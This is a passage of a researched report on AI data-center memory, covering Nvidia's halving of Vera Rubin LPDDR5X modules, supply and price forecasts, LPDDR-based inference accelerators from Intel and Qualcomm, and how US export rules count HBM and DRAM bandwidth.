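Nvidia sells Vera mainly in two kinds of rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72 has 36 Vera CPUs and 72 Rubin GPUs. It holds 1.5 TB of LPDDR5X per CPU, or 54 TB in total, and 20.7 TB of HBM4. In an early datasheet, Nvidia gave the combined total as "75 TB of fast-access memory".

The rack's network processors also have LPDDR5X, totaling 2.3 TB per rack according to *메기남 등장* (Kim and Kim, 2026), a report for the South Korean broker Hana Securities. The equivalent processors in the GB200 rack use DDR5.

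The other product, the Vera CPU Rack, has 256 Vera CPUs, no GPUs and up to 400 TB of LPDDR5X with a total bandwidth of about 300 TB/s. Nvidia designed it for AI agents and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. For example, a model learning to program writes code while running on GPUs, and CPUs compile and test that code. Each test runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that often has a CPU core to itself. The rack has 22,528 cores, so it can run that many single-core sandboxes at once, each with about 17 GB of memory. Nvidia delivered the first Vera systems to Anthropic, OpenAI, Oracle and SpaceXAI.

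None of the CPU rack's main memory is HBM, although the rack does part of a model's training. It uses the same LPDDR5X modules as the NVL72, so the two compete for supply. One CPU rack with its maximum memory uses as much LPDDR5X as seven NVL72 racks.

### Why Nvidia halved the modules

In November 2025, the research firm Counterpoint warned that Nvidia had become a buyer of low-power memory "on the scale of a major smartphone maker", and that server-memory prices could double by the end of 2026 (Baptista, *Nvidia shift to smartphone-style memory could double server-memory prices by end-2026*). That forecast was too low, and by September 2026 Korean analysts expected contract prices for server DRAM to rise about 270% over the year, to almost four times their previous level (*2027년 추정치 상향 구간 진입* (2026)). Contract prices for phone LPDDR5X were also on course to triple in the first half of 2026,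 according to TrendForce figures in Kim and Kim's report.

On June 10, 2026, TrendForce reported that Nvidia had decided to halve the SOCAMM capacity of its Vera Rubin superchips. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron's preliminary production plans for 2027 covered only about 60% of Nvidia's estimated needs, and TrendForce saw little room for increases.

With 60% of the memory it needed, Nvidia could build only 60% of the planned CPUs with full memory capacity. If each CPU had half as much memory, the same supply would be enough for 120% of the planned number. TrendForce described the change as a way to ship more CPUs and did not expect Nvidia's total memory demand to fall.

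Meritz Research (2026), another Korean broker, had given details of the orders five days earlier, citing supply-chain contacts. It said Nvidia had halved its order for 192 GB modules, increased its order for 96 GB modules almost sixfold and ordered 50% more 64 GB modules. Total capacity on order rose by 10 to 20%.

Meritz's figures also suggest that the cut didn't apply to every system. Leaving aside the 64 GB modules, total capacity could rise by that much only if 96 GB modules originally made up about an eighth of it. Roughly a quarter of the modules would still be 192 GB after the change. Some customers may therefore be getting the full 1.5 TB per CPU, although Meritz doesn't say which systems the larger modules are for.

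Another explanation for the shortage, from a note by the Korean fund HANARO ETF, is that some memory makers were reluctant to supply more SOCAMM, despite pressure from Nvidia, because too many modules failed testing and profit margins were low. This fits TrendForce's account, since a supplier that earns more from other memory has little reason to expand SOCAMM production.

HBM production worsens the shortage because HBM needs far more silicon per gigabyte than other DRAM. DS Investment & Securities (2026), citing TrendForce, expected HBM to use 22% of DRAM wafers in 2026 but provide only 9% of the bits. At those rates, a gigabyte of HBM uses nearly three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of other DRAM.

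Nvidia has also looked for new suppliers. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Taps Taiwanese Nanya Technology's LPDDR5X Memory For Vera Rubin Platform* cites a Taiwanese report that Taiwan's Nanya Technology will provide LPDDR5X for Vera Rubin. Nanya would be the first supplier of this memory from outside the three companies that dominate HBM.

#### What the memory costs

In July 2026, cost estimates from the Chinese broker GF Securities reached the trade press. They appear in TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halves Vera Rubin SOCAMM Capacity* (2026):

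| Modules in an NVL72 rack | LPDDR5X | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 192 GB, as first planned | about 55 TB | about $1.2 million |
| 96 GB | about 28 TB | about $586,000 |
| A quarter of the original capacity | about 14 TB | about $293,000 |

The 55 TB and Nvidia's 54 TB refer to the same configuration. Eight 192 GB modules hold 1,536 GB, which Nvidia rounds down to 1.5 TB before multiplying by 36.

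All three estimates work out to a little over $21 per gigabyte. The same article cites a forecast by another broker, Bernstein, that HBM4 will cost $53 per gigabyte by 2027. HBM would then cost about 2.5 times as much as LPDDR5X, down from more than three times in Nvidia's 2022 comparison. At these prices, the LPDDR5X in a full rack would have cost slightly more than the roughly $1.1 million of HBM.

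The article also says that, without the cut, memory would make up about 29% of the rack's $2.1 million parts cost, and that Nvidia prefers 20%. These figures are inconsistent, because the original LPDDR5X alone would be 57% of $2.1 million. The 29% is much closer to the LPDDR5X's share after the cut, so it may refer to that configuration and exclude HBM.

Cost was probably a secondary reason for the cut. A company that mainly wanted to save money would have bought less memory in total, but both TrendForce and Meritz say Nvidia still wanted at least as much as before.

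### What Nvidia's specifications now say

Nvidia first listed the NVL72 with 54 TB of LPDDR5X, as in the specification table that Wccftech reproduced. By October 2026, Nvidia had changed 1.5 TB per CPU to "up to" 1.5 TB, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Módosultak az NVIDIA Vera Rubin specifikációi* (2026). In November, Nvidia listed "up to 54 TB" and said the rack was in full production.

The new wording is consistent with 27 TB but doesn't confirm it. Nvidia's example of a 100-megawatt data center still uses the full 1.5 TB of LPDDR5X per CPU, or up to 30 petabytes (30,000 TB) for 40,000 GPUs.

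In the June 2026 datasheet, Nvidia added a footnote to the CPU rack's 400 TB maximum: "200 TB recommended config." That is about 780 GB for each of the 256 CPUs, close to the 768 GB that eight 96 GB modules provide. So Nvidia recommends half the maximum capacity, at least for this rack. At that capacity, a sandbox would have about 9 GB of memory instead of 17.

The NVL72 has no such footnote, and Nvidia doesn't publish the capacity of the racks it has shipped. The evidence for 27 TB comes from analysts at TrendForce, GF Securities, Meritz and Daishin Securities. Daishin's Ryu Hyung-geun also reported eight 96 GB modules per CPU, according to Edaily. The analysts may share some supply-chain sources, but their reports and the CPU rack's footnote together make it likely that the NVL72's LPDDR5X capacity was halved.

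The amount of LPDDR5X that a single large customer will use is highly uncertain. Nvidia says that an AI data center planned with the Japanese company Noetra will have 27,500 Rubin GPUs and 13,750 Vera CPUs. The GPUs would have about 7.9 petabytes of HBM4, while the CPUs could have 20.6 petabytes of LPDDR5X or half that, depending on the memory modules.

Nvidia also lowered its HBM bandwidth figures in October, as Amir (2026) reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. Bandwidth fell from 22 to 19.2 TB/s per GPU and from 1,580 to 1,400 TB/s for the NVL72 rack, whose HBM capacity stayed the same. With eight stacks per GPU, 19.2 TB/s is about 9.4 Gb/s per pin, still above the JEDEC standard.

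### The share outside HBM, system by system

The table below compares Vera Rubin with Nvidia's earlier systems. The share outside HBM is the LPDDR5X figure divided by the sum of the LPDDR5X and HBM figures. It excludes the network processors' memory, which would add about one or two percentage points to Vera Rubin's capacity share.

| System | LPDDR5X | HBM | Capacity outside HBM | LPDDR5X bandwidth | HBM bandwidth | Bandwidth outside HBM |
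|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GH200, most CPU memory and least HBM | 480 GB | 96 GB | 83% | 0.38 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 9% |
| GH200, least CPU memory and most HBM | 120 GB | 144 GB | 45% | 0.51 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s | 9% |
| GB200 NVL72 | 17.3 TB | 13.4 TB | 56% | 14–18 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2–3% |
| GB300 NVL72 | 17.3 TB | 20.7 TB | 45% | 14–18 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2–3% |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, 192 GB modules | 54 TB | 20.7 TB | 72% | 43 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s | 3% |
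| Vera Rubin NVL72, 96 GB modules | 27 TB | 20.7 TB | 57% | 43 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s | 3% |

The GB200 capacities come from Kim and Kim, with 480 GB for each Grace CPU. The HBM capacity of GB300 follows from the 288 GB per GPU in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* (2025). The rest of the GB300 row is based on *Vera Rubin NVL72* (chuanli11, 2026), which reports that Vera Rubin was to have three times the CPU memory and 2.74 times the HBM bandwidth of GB300. Dividing Vera Rubin's originally announced 1,580 TB/s by 2.74 gives about 577 TB/s, which matches 8 TB/s for each of 72 GPUs. Grace's bandwidth is given as a range because it is rated at 384 GB/s with its larger memory and 512 GB/s with its smaller one.

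The share of memory capacity outside HBM was 83% in the GH200 with the most CPU memory, then fell to 56% in GB200 and 45% in GB300. Vera Rubin was going to raise it to 72%, but with the smaller modules it is 57%.

Compared with GH200, GB200 halved the LPDDR5X per GPU to 240 GB and roughly doubled the HBM. GB300 kept the 240 GB and raised HBM by half. Vera Rubin would have more than tripled the LPDDR5X to 750 GB per GPU, but with the smaller modules each GPU gets 375 GB, which is less than in the largest GH200 configuration.

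LPDDR5X provides only 2 to 3% of the memory bandwidth in all the racks. Halving the modules' capacity doesn't change this, because a 96 GB module can have as many data pins as a 192 GB one and run them at the same speed. Meritz found no change to the design of the modules' circuit boards. The GPUs can't use all of the LPDDR5X bandwidth, because the links in an NVL72 carry about 32 TB/s from the CPUs to the GPUs, which is 2.3% of what the GPUs can draw from HBM and LPDDR5X together.

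The capacity share affects how large a model a rack can hold, and the bandwidth share affects how quickly the rack can run it.

#### Separate CPU racks and Rubin Ultra

A data center might use more LPDDR5X than its NVL72 racks contain. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) reports that AI servers are moving from about one CPU for every four GPUs towards one for each, because AI agents need so much ordinary computing. An NVL72 has one CPU for every two GPUs, so an operator who wanted equal numbers of CPUs and GPUs could add one CPU rack for every seven NVL72 racks. With the reduced LPDDR5X capacity in both types of rack, the share of memory outside HBM would return to about 72%.

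The amount of HBM could also change. Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's planned next GPU, was to have 1 TB of HBM in each package, according to HANARO ETF. In August 2026, TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* reported that Nvidia was considering shorter stacks and the older HBM4 because of the DRAM shortage and doubts about when the newer HBM4E would be ready. DS Investment & Securities expects 384 GB per GPU, and the designs being tested have as little as 192 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*.

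If each GPU kept 375 GB of LPDDR5X, the share of memory outside HBM would be 27% with 1 TB of HBM, 49% with 384 GB and 66% with 192 GB. Nvidia hadn't settled the design as of August, so it is uncertain whether the share will next rise or fall.

### How much LPDDR5X goes into AI servers

Kim and Kim have the most detailed estimate for the industry. They expect AI servers to need 3.14 billion GB of LPDDR in 2026 and 6.04 billion GB in 2027, or 22% and 36% of the world's supply. The 2027 figure is slightly more than they expect Apple and Samsung to need for all their phones.

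Memory analysts often count in gigabits, which would make the totals eight times smaller, but these are gigabytes, as the calculation behind them confirms. Kim and Kim start with the investment plans of large technology companies and estimate that Nvidia will ship 13.68 million GPUs in 2027. They assume that 40% will be Rubin and that each pair of GPUs has one CPU:

5.47 million Rubin GPUs ÷ 2 × 1,500 GB ≈ 4.1 billion GB

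The Grace CPUs sold with Blackwell GPUs add 1.94 billion GB at 480 GB each.

Kim and Kim published their report in May, before news of the cut, and assumed 1.5 TB for every Vera. The Korean press still used their totals in November (Kwon, 2026, *삼성전자, 에이전틱 AI 시대 서버 메모리로 '소캠2' 제시*). If each Vera had half the memory and the number of CPUs stayed the same, the 2027 total would be about 4 billion GB, or 24% of supply. The 2026 total would hardly change, since Kim and Kim expected Rubin to make up only about 5% of that year's GPUs.

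Demand could return to 6 billion GB, because Nvidia plans to use the memory it saves to build more CPUs, and Kim and Kim don't count separate CPU racks. If supply covered only 60% of that demand, as TrendForce's June figure suggests, AI servers would get about 3.6 billion GB.

Other estimates also support the lower figure. Ryu at Daishin Securities expects Korean companies to supply 18 billion gigabits (2.25 billion GB) of LPDDR5X and SOCAMM in 2026 and 29 billion gigabits (3.6 billion GB) in 2027. These totals appear to be for Nvidia's CPUs and leave out Micron. Kim and Kim's own charts have a separate entry for LPDDR in data centers, at 2.3 billion GB in 2026 and 4.1 billion GB in 2027. Kim and Kim don't explain how this entry relates to their AI-server estimate, but it may be an industry count of largely the same memory.

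#### Compared with HBM

HBM shipments in gigabytes have to be derived from other estimates. Hana Securities (2026) puts LPDDR supply at 14.6 billion GB in 2026, or about a third of all DRAM, which implies about 44 billion GB of DRAM in total. HBM's 9% share of the bits is therefore about 3.9 billion GB.

For 2027, the same method gives 6.6 billion GB of HBM, or 13% of 51 billion GB of DRAM. TrendForce's August forecast of 50 to 60% growth in HBM gives slightly less, at 5.9 to 6.3 billion GB.

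| Billion GB | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| LPDDR for AI servers, before the cut | 3.1 | 6.0 |
| LPDDR for AI servers, after the cut with the same number of CPUs | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| HBM | 3.9 | 5.9–6.6 |
| LPDDR as a share of the two, before the cut | 44% | 48–51% |
| LPDDR as a share of the two, after the cut | 43% | 38–40% |

The HBM figures could easily be wrong by 10% or more, because "about a third" is a rough estimate. They also combine forecasts from different months. But the total capacities of HBM and LPDDR are clearly similar, and LPDDR probably accounts for between two-fifths and half of the combined total.

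This share is lower than in most of Nvidia's racks because the two totals cover different machines. Kim and Kim count LPDDR only for Nvidia's CPUs, while the HBM total includes HBM on chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and others. Many of those companies' servers use DDR5 for their CPUs, and the table leaves out this memory even though it is also outside HBM.

AI servers could use a large amount of DDR5. The September report by Korean analysts puts HBM and DDR5 server modules together at about 51% of all DRAM bits in 2026. If HBM is 9%, the modules are about 42%, or 18 billion GB, almost five times as much as HBM. Most of these modules probably go into ordinary servers, and the report doesn't give the share used in AI servers. If AI servers took just a fifth, their DDR5 would have nearly the same capacity as all the HBM made that year.

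#### The forecast for 2028 to 2030

TrendForce forecasts that AI servers could overtake smartphones as the largest market for low-power DRAM between 2028 and 2030. It notes that companies other than Nvidia have begun to consider this memory for their own AI chips.

The early end of that range is possible but would be hard to reach on Kim and Kim's figures. They expect phones to need 9.5 billion GB in 2027 and AI servers 6 billion. If both grew by as much in 2028 as in 2027, AI servers would need 8.9 billion GB that year, compared with about 10 billion for phones, and would overtake phones in 2029. If AI servers started from 4 billion GB instead, their demand would have to grow by about 40% a year to pass 10 billion in 2030. AI servers may overtake phones sooner if phone makers buy less memory. By March 2026, high memory prices had already led Xiaomi, one of the largest phone makers, to cut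 its planned shipments for the year by 18%.

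## 2025 to 2026: AI accelerators that use LPDDR5X as their main memory

In Nvidia's racks, LPDDR5X is attached to the CPUs, and the GPUs have their own HBM. Some AI accelerators (the chips that do a model's calculations), such as Meta's MTIA 2i, use LPDDR instead of HBM. In October 2025, Intel and Qualcomm announced LPDDR-based accelerators for large language model inference, which means running a model that has already been trained.

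### Intel's Crescent Island

Intel (2025) first described Crescent Island as a data-center GPU with 160 GB of LPDDR5X. By August 2026 the maximum had tripled to 480 GB. Intel's own card still has 160 GB, and only cards from partner companies can have more, according to *Crescent Island*, a talk by two of Intel's chip architects (Mohan and Jiang, 2026).

In October 2026 Intel renamed Crescent Island the GPU D-series and said it has 1.5 TB/s of memory bandwidth and can do 1.3 petaflops (1,300 trillion operations per second) in FP8, an 8-bit number format. Killian (2026), in *Intel GPU D-Series Turns Crescent Island Into A 1.3 PFLOPS AI Beast*, reports a memory interface 1,280 bits wide, two and a half times as wide as Grace's. At the standard 9.6 Gb/s per pin, that width gives 1,536 GB/s, which matches Intel's figure.

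The card draws 350 watts, uses air cooling and fits a standard PCIe slot, so a company can put it in servers it already owns. Intel says one card can run a model with 300 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take 300 GB and would need a partner's card. To fit on Intel's own 160 GB card, they would have to be compressed to four bits per parameter. They would then take 150 GB, leaving little room for a KV cache.

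Mohan and Jiang also say that error correction uses none of the card's memory capacity or bandwidth, whereas on Grace it uses a sixteenth of both. They call the method "ECC over DMI". DMI pins are extra pins on LPDDR5X chips that normally carry signals about how to handle each byte of data. Intel's design apparently uses them for check bits, though Mohan and Jiang don't explain in the talk where the memory stores those bits.

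Intel was supplying samples to some customers by October 13, 2026, according to Kwon's (2026) *인텔, AI 추론용 GPU 'D시리즈' 공개…에이전틱 AI 시장 공략*. TechSpot expects general availability in 2027.

### Qualcomm's AI200 and AI250

Before the AI200, Qualcomm had a data-center card with low-power memory, the Cloud AI 100 Ultra, which has 128 GB of the older LPDDR4X and 548 GB/s of bandwidth. Qualcomm's product page, *AI200*, lists 768 GB of LPDDR per card, six times as much. It also lists a liquid-cooled rack of 56 cards with 43 TB of memory and 414 TB/s of bandwidth. Qualcomm's *Inference‑first architecture built for hyperscale* gives 38.6 TB for the same rack. Qualcomm doesn't explain the difference of about 10%, which could be memory reserved for error correction.

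The bandwidth comes to about 7.4 TB/s per card, close to the 8 TB/s of a Blackwell GPU with HBM. A card using LPDDR5X at 9.6 Gb/s per pin would need about 6,200 data pins to reach it, twelve times as many as a Grace CPU has. Qualcomm doesn't say how many pins or processors a card has. The power budget would allow this bandwidth. Moving that much data would take 300 to 500 watts at 5 to 8.5 picojoules per bit, the range of the LPDDR5X estimates from MemExplorer and Micron's test, and the 140-kilowatt rack has 2,500 watts for each card.

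LPDDR5X has much less bandwidth per package than HBM, but a designer with enough board space can increase an accelerator's total memory bandwidth by adding packages.

On November 17, 2026, Qualcomm and the cloud company Cirrascale said that selected customers could evaluate the AI200 on their own workloads. Samples of its successor, the AI250, are due in mid-2027, according to Qualcomm (2026).

The AI250 is different because its memory does some of the calculating. ABI Research's *Qualcomm Challenges HBM Dependence in AI Inference* describes a stack of LPDDR dies joined to a small accelerator by through-silicon vias. The accelerator handles operations that need a lot of data but little arithmetic, and sends the results to the main processor. Qualcomm calls the technology High Bandwidth Compute (HBC).

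Qualcomm's *AI250* lists an "effective" bandwidth of 133 TB/s per card, 18 times that of the AI200. This figure is the bandwidth inside the memory packages, and the main processor can't draw data that fast. HBC is physically similar to HBM, with stacked dies and vertical connections, and whether a treaty's definition of HBM would cover it depends on the wording.

The table adds the MI455X, an HBM accelerator that AMD (2026) launched in July. The last column is capacity divided by bandwidth, using the full 1.5 TB/s for Intel's own card.

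| Accelerator | Memory | Bandwidth | FP8 petaflops | Status, December 2026 | Time to read all memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel D-series, Intel's card | 160 GB LPDDR5X | 1.5 TB/s | 1.3 | Samples | 107 ms |
| Intel D-series, partners' cards | up to 480 GB LPDDR5X | 1.5 TB/s | 1.3 | Announced | 320 ms |
| Qualcomm AI200 | 768 GB LPDDR5X | 7.4 TB/s | Not listed | Customer evaluation | 104 ms |
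| Qualcomm AI250 | 768 GB, stacked (HBC) | 133 TB/s "effective" | Not listed | Samples due mid-2027 | 6 ms, inside the stacks |
| AMD MI455X | 432 GB HBM4 | 23.3 TB/s | 20 | Launched | 19 ms |

### Why leave out HBM?

Lower cost is one reason these accelerators use LPDDR5X. In its announcement, reproduced in Yole Group's *Qualcomm unveils AI200 and AI250*, Qualcomm says the AI200 uses LPDDR for "higher memory capacity and lower cost". The analysts' prices for Vera Rubin's memory give a rough idea of the saving. At $21 per gigabyte, 480 GB of LPDDR5X costs about $10,000, while the MI455X's 432 GB of HBM4 would cost about $23,000 at the forecast price of $53.

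HBM still provides more bandwidth for the money. Those prices work out to about $6,700 per TB/s for the 480 GB Intel card and $1,000 per TB/s for the HBM-based MI455X.

Intel argues that newer models need memory capacity more than memory speed. Mohan and Jiang compare Llama 2 70B, which uses all its weights for every token, with Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters. Kimi K2 takes up 7.5 times as much memory, but the processor reads 4.4 times fewer bytes for each token.

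The argument is sound, but the second number overstates the benefit. The ratios seem to compare Llama with 16-bit weights to Kimi K2 with 8-bit weights, and using 8-bit weights would also halve Llama's size. At equal precision, the bytes read would fall by a factor of about 2.2. The comparison also applies only to a single user, whereas a busy server reads most of the experts on every pass.

Mohan and Jiang's other argument concerns speculative decoding, in which a small, fast program guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. With eight guesses, the mixture-of-experts models in their talk produced 2.9 to 4.9 tokens per pass instead of one, except for a model with unusually few experts. The method uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle while the processor waits for memory, but doubling the number of guesses doubles the arithmetic and yields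 only 39% more tokens.

Even with one user, the guessed tokens may need different experts. If experts were chosen independently for each token, eight tokens would use about 22% of the experts in a typical DeepSeek-V3 layer, seven times as many as one token. Reading the extra experts from memory could cancel the gain from guessing, although neighbouring tokens probably share some experts.

In its slides, Intel compares the 160 GB card with an unnamed 96 GB GPU. ServeTheHome suspects this is Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Server, which also has no HBM, so HBM cards may not be Intel's main competition.

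The HBM shortage gives designers another reason to switch to LPDDR5X. In 2026 AMD moved from HBM to LPDDR5X in its Versal chips, whose circuits customers can reconfigure for jobs such as networking and signal processing. This suggests that when HBM is scarce, designers will first replace it in products that need its speed less. The change is weak evidence about whether LPDDR5X could replace HBM in training, because Versal chips are not training accelerators.

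### Operations per byte

Dividing a chip's computing rate by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations it can do in the time it takes to read one byte. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of a program that does fewer operations than this per byte read, because the processor has to wait for data, while the computing rate limits a program that does more.

For FP8 calculations, the two chips come out almost the same:

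- Intel D-series: 1,300 trillion ÷ 1.5 trillion ≈ 870 operations per byte
- AMD MI455X: 20,000 trillion ÷ 23.3 trillion ≈ 860 operations per byte

Nvidia's Rubin has a similar ratio of compute to memory bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Crescent Island AI accelerator officially powers new GPU D-Series products* lists Rubin at 17.5 petaflops, which at 19.2 TB/s is about 910 floating-point operations per byte. Qualcomm lists no computing rate for the AI200, so its ratio is unknown.

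Intel's card has about one-fifteenth of the MI455X's bandwidth and about one-fifteenth of its computing rate, so its bandwidth isn't unusually low for its computing power. Its 480 GB of memory is slightly more than the MI455X has, which gives it far more memory relative to its computing power.

#### What the ratio means for inference

Generating text for one user takes about two operations per weight for each token, or two per byte with 8-bit weights. Both chips can do more than 400 times as many operations in the time they take to read a byte from memory, so nearly all their computing power goes unused. A server would have to process about 430 tokens per pass to use either chip fully, and more with a mixture-of-experts model.

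Qwen3-235B takes up 235 GB at 8 bits per weight, so it fits on either a 480 GB Intel card or an MI455X. It uses 22 billion parameters per token, so for one user, Intel's bandwidth allows at most 68 tokens per second and AMD's about 1,060. Sixty-eight tokens per second is faster than most people read, but an agent that writes thousands of tokens before each action would benefit from the MI455X's higher speed.

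The larger chip also processes long prompts faster. A model can process all the tokens in a prompt together, so computing power limits the speed. At half its peak rate, the Intel card would need about 7 seconds for a 100,000-token prompt, compared with less than half a second for the MI455X. These figures exclude the attention calculations, which add more work as the prompt grows.

#### What it means for training

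Training also processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights, so arithmetic usually limits it more than memory does. Because the two cards have similar ratios of compute to memory bandwidth, bandwidth is no greater an obstacle to training on Intel's card than on AMD's. But it would take about 15 Intel cards to match one MI455X, and they would have to exchange data constantly.

### Has anyone trained a large model with LPDDR alone?

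There appears to be no public evidence that anyone has trained a large language model on hardware with LPDDR as its only memory. The experiments with SuperOffload and MegaTrain kept much of the training data in LPDDR5X, but the GPUs used HBM for their calculations. Intel and Qualcomm present their cards as inference products and describe no training runs. An unpublicised run, or one with a small model, could easily have gone unnoticed.

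Such training may still be possible despite the lack of examples. The Intel and Qualcomm cards have only just reached their first customers, who want them for inference. Intel's chip supports BF16, a 16-bit format widely used in training. Its FP8 rate is about two-thirds that of a Hopper GPU, which companies have used to train many large models.

A model with 25 billion parameters needs 400 GB for its weights, gradients and optimizer state, so a complete copy fits on a 480 GB Intel card. This rough calculation of what might be possible assumes that each card trains its own copy on part of a batch of 33.6 million tokens, the size Nvidia used for DeepSeek-V3, and that the cards then combine their gradients. It also assumes that the chip's 16-bit rate is half its FP8 rate and that the chip sustains half of that 16-bit rate, or 325 trillion operations per second. A 16-lane PCIe 5 connection carries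 about 64 GB/s each way, and the network between servers would have to match that rate.

| Time per training step | 512 cards | 10,000 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 30 s | 1.5 s |
| Combining gradients | 1.6 s | 1.6 s |
| Updating the weights | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Share spent on computation | 94% | 43% |

With 512 cards, training on 500 billion tokens would take less than six days. Real software would be slower, but even at a quarter of that speed, training would finish in about three weeks. With 10,000 cards, more than half the time would go to work other than computation unless the software could overlap the two. The connection between cards is the main cause, and the LPDDR5X accounts for only the half-second update.

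Larger models would be harder to train. A trillion-parameter model needs about 16 TB of memory for the same data, which would take at least 34 of these cards. The cards would have to exchange intermediate results throughout each step, over connections with about a seventh of the bandwidth of the NVLink between Hopper GPUs. That would probably make training slow and expensive, so a company that could buy HBM accelerators would have little reason to try it. A developer that couldn't get HBM might accept the slower, more expensive training.

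## 2024 to 2026: How export rules and treaty drafts count memory

A developer in China may have to do without HBM because, since December 2024, companies have needed a US licence to send it there. The requirement usually applies to foreign makers too, because they rely on American technology. The rule defines HBM numerically. Another US rule, from January 2026, uses the memory bandwidth of finished AI chips as a criterion. No published draft of an AI treaty appears to count only HBM, and the draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, sets its limit in terms of computing rate.

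### The US control on HBM

The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The Bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. It measures what it calls memory bandwidth density:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area in mm²

Memory with a bandwidth above 2 GB/s per mm² needs a licence for export to China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. The area is that of the stack, or of the package if the stack is packaged. The Bureau normally refuses a licence if the buyer's headquarters or parent company is in one of those places, and normally grants it otherwise. According to the Bureau, every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the threshold.

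The test doesn't depend on how many dies the memory has, how they connect or whether the product follows a JEDEC standard, so a manufacturer can't avoid the control with a non-standard design. The Bureau chose bandwidth per area over bandwidth alone because a chip designer could otherwise get around the limit by using more, smaller stacks.

The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* gives an area of about 100 to 125 mm² for an HBM die and a bandwidth of 461 GB/s for HBM2E. The table is based on the assumptions that HBM4 has a similar area and that an LPDDR5X package measures 12 by 15 mm.

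| Memory | Bandwidth | Area | GB/s per mm² | Relative to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 stack | 2,048 GB/s | 100–125 mm² | 16–20 | 8 to 10 times above |
| HBM2E stack | 461 GB/s | 100–125 mm² | 3.7–4.6 | About twice |
| LPDDR5X package, 32 data pins | 38.4 GB/s | 180 mm² | 0.21 | About one-ninth |
| SOCAMM2 module | 153.6 GB/s | 1,260 mm² | 0.12 | About one-sixteenth |

The assumed areas barely affect the result. An HBM4 stack of 200 mm² would still have five times the threshold density. LPDDR5X is far below the threshold, and a package would have to be smaller than 19.2 mm², or about 4.4 mm on each side, to exceed it. The SOCAMM2 figure is only for comparison, since the rule applies to packages and stacks, not to whole modules.

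The choice of area leaves a possible loophole, because a manufacturer could lower a stack's calculated density by putting it in an oversized package. For HBM2E, a package about 15.2 millimetres square would be enough. HBM4 would need one 32 millimetres square, which would take up far too much space beside a processor. There is no sign that anyone has tried this.

#### Slower HBM and finished chips

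The Bureau made an exception for HBM with a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per mm². The first HBM2 stacks delivered 256 GB/s, or 2.0 to 2.6 GB/s per mm² at the areas above. They would probably qualify for the exception, but HBM2E would not.

The exception lets companies from the United States and allied countries send this slower HBM to packaging plants in China that a US or allied company owns and runs. The exporter must track how much HBM it sends and how much comes back, and must resolve any discrepancy or report it to the Bureau. Treaty inspectors would need similar records for the whole industry.

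The HBM control no longer applies once the memory is part of a package whose main function is processing. At that point, the Bureau looks mainly at the chip's Total Processing Performance (TPP) and at its performance density, which relates computing power to the area of the silicon. TPP combines the computing rate with the size of the numbers:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

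Nvidia's H100, a Hopper GPU, does 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or 15,840. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying by the length gives roughly the same TPP at either length.

TPP doesn't include memory. Two chips with the same processor would have the same TPP even if one had HBM and the other had much slower LPDDR5X.

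### Total DRAM bandwidth

In January 2026 the US government added a memory limit for finished chips, as part of a change that made some exports to China easier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. It lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

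Total DRAM bandwidth covers every type of DRAM that the chip reads directly, inside or outside its package. The Bureau gives HBM and GDDR, the memory used on graphics cards, as examples. It doesn't mention LPDDR, but LPDDR5X is DRAM, so its bandwidth counts when an accelerator uses it as main memory. Memory built into the processor, such as that of Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX, isn't DRAM and doesn't count.

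If a chip reaches DRAM through a connection to another chip, the exporter can leave that memory out of the total as long as its bandwidth is part of the chip's "interconnect bandwidth". Applicants must report interconnect bandwidth, but the rule sets no limit on it.

A Hopper GPU reads Grace's LPDDR5X over NVLink-C2C, so this memory probably falls under the exclusion. Counting it would not change whether a GH200 meets the limit. The version with the fastest HBM has 4,900 GB/s, and adding the fastest LPDDR5X, at 512 GB/s, would raise the total to only 5,412 GB/s.

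The table applies the two limits to chips from earlier in the report. The TPP figures for Intel, AMD and Rubin use their 8-bit computing rates.

| Chip | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper GPU in a GH200 | 15,840 | 4,900 GB/s | Yes |
| Intel D-series | 10,400 | 1,536 GB/s | Yes |
| Qualcomm AI200 | Not listed | 7,400 GB/s per card | No, if the card has one processor |
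| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 19,200 GB/s | No |
| AMD MI455X | 160,000 | 23,300 GB/s | No |

A bandwidth limit can cover a product with no HBM, such as the AI200. However, the limit applies to each chip, so if an AI200 card has two processors, each would have about 3,700 GB/s, well below the limit.

Intel's card is below both limits whether it has 160 GB or 480 GB of memory, because the rule doesn't limit capacity. It still probably wouldn't qualify for case-by-case review, since the Bureau intended the policy for chips already on sale in the United States in January 2026.

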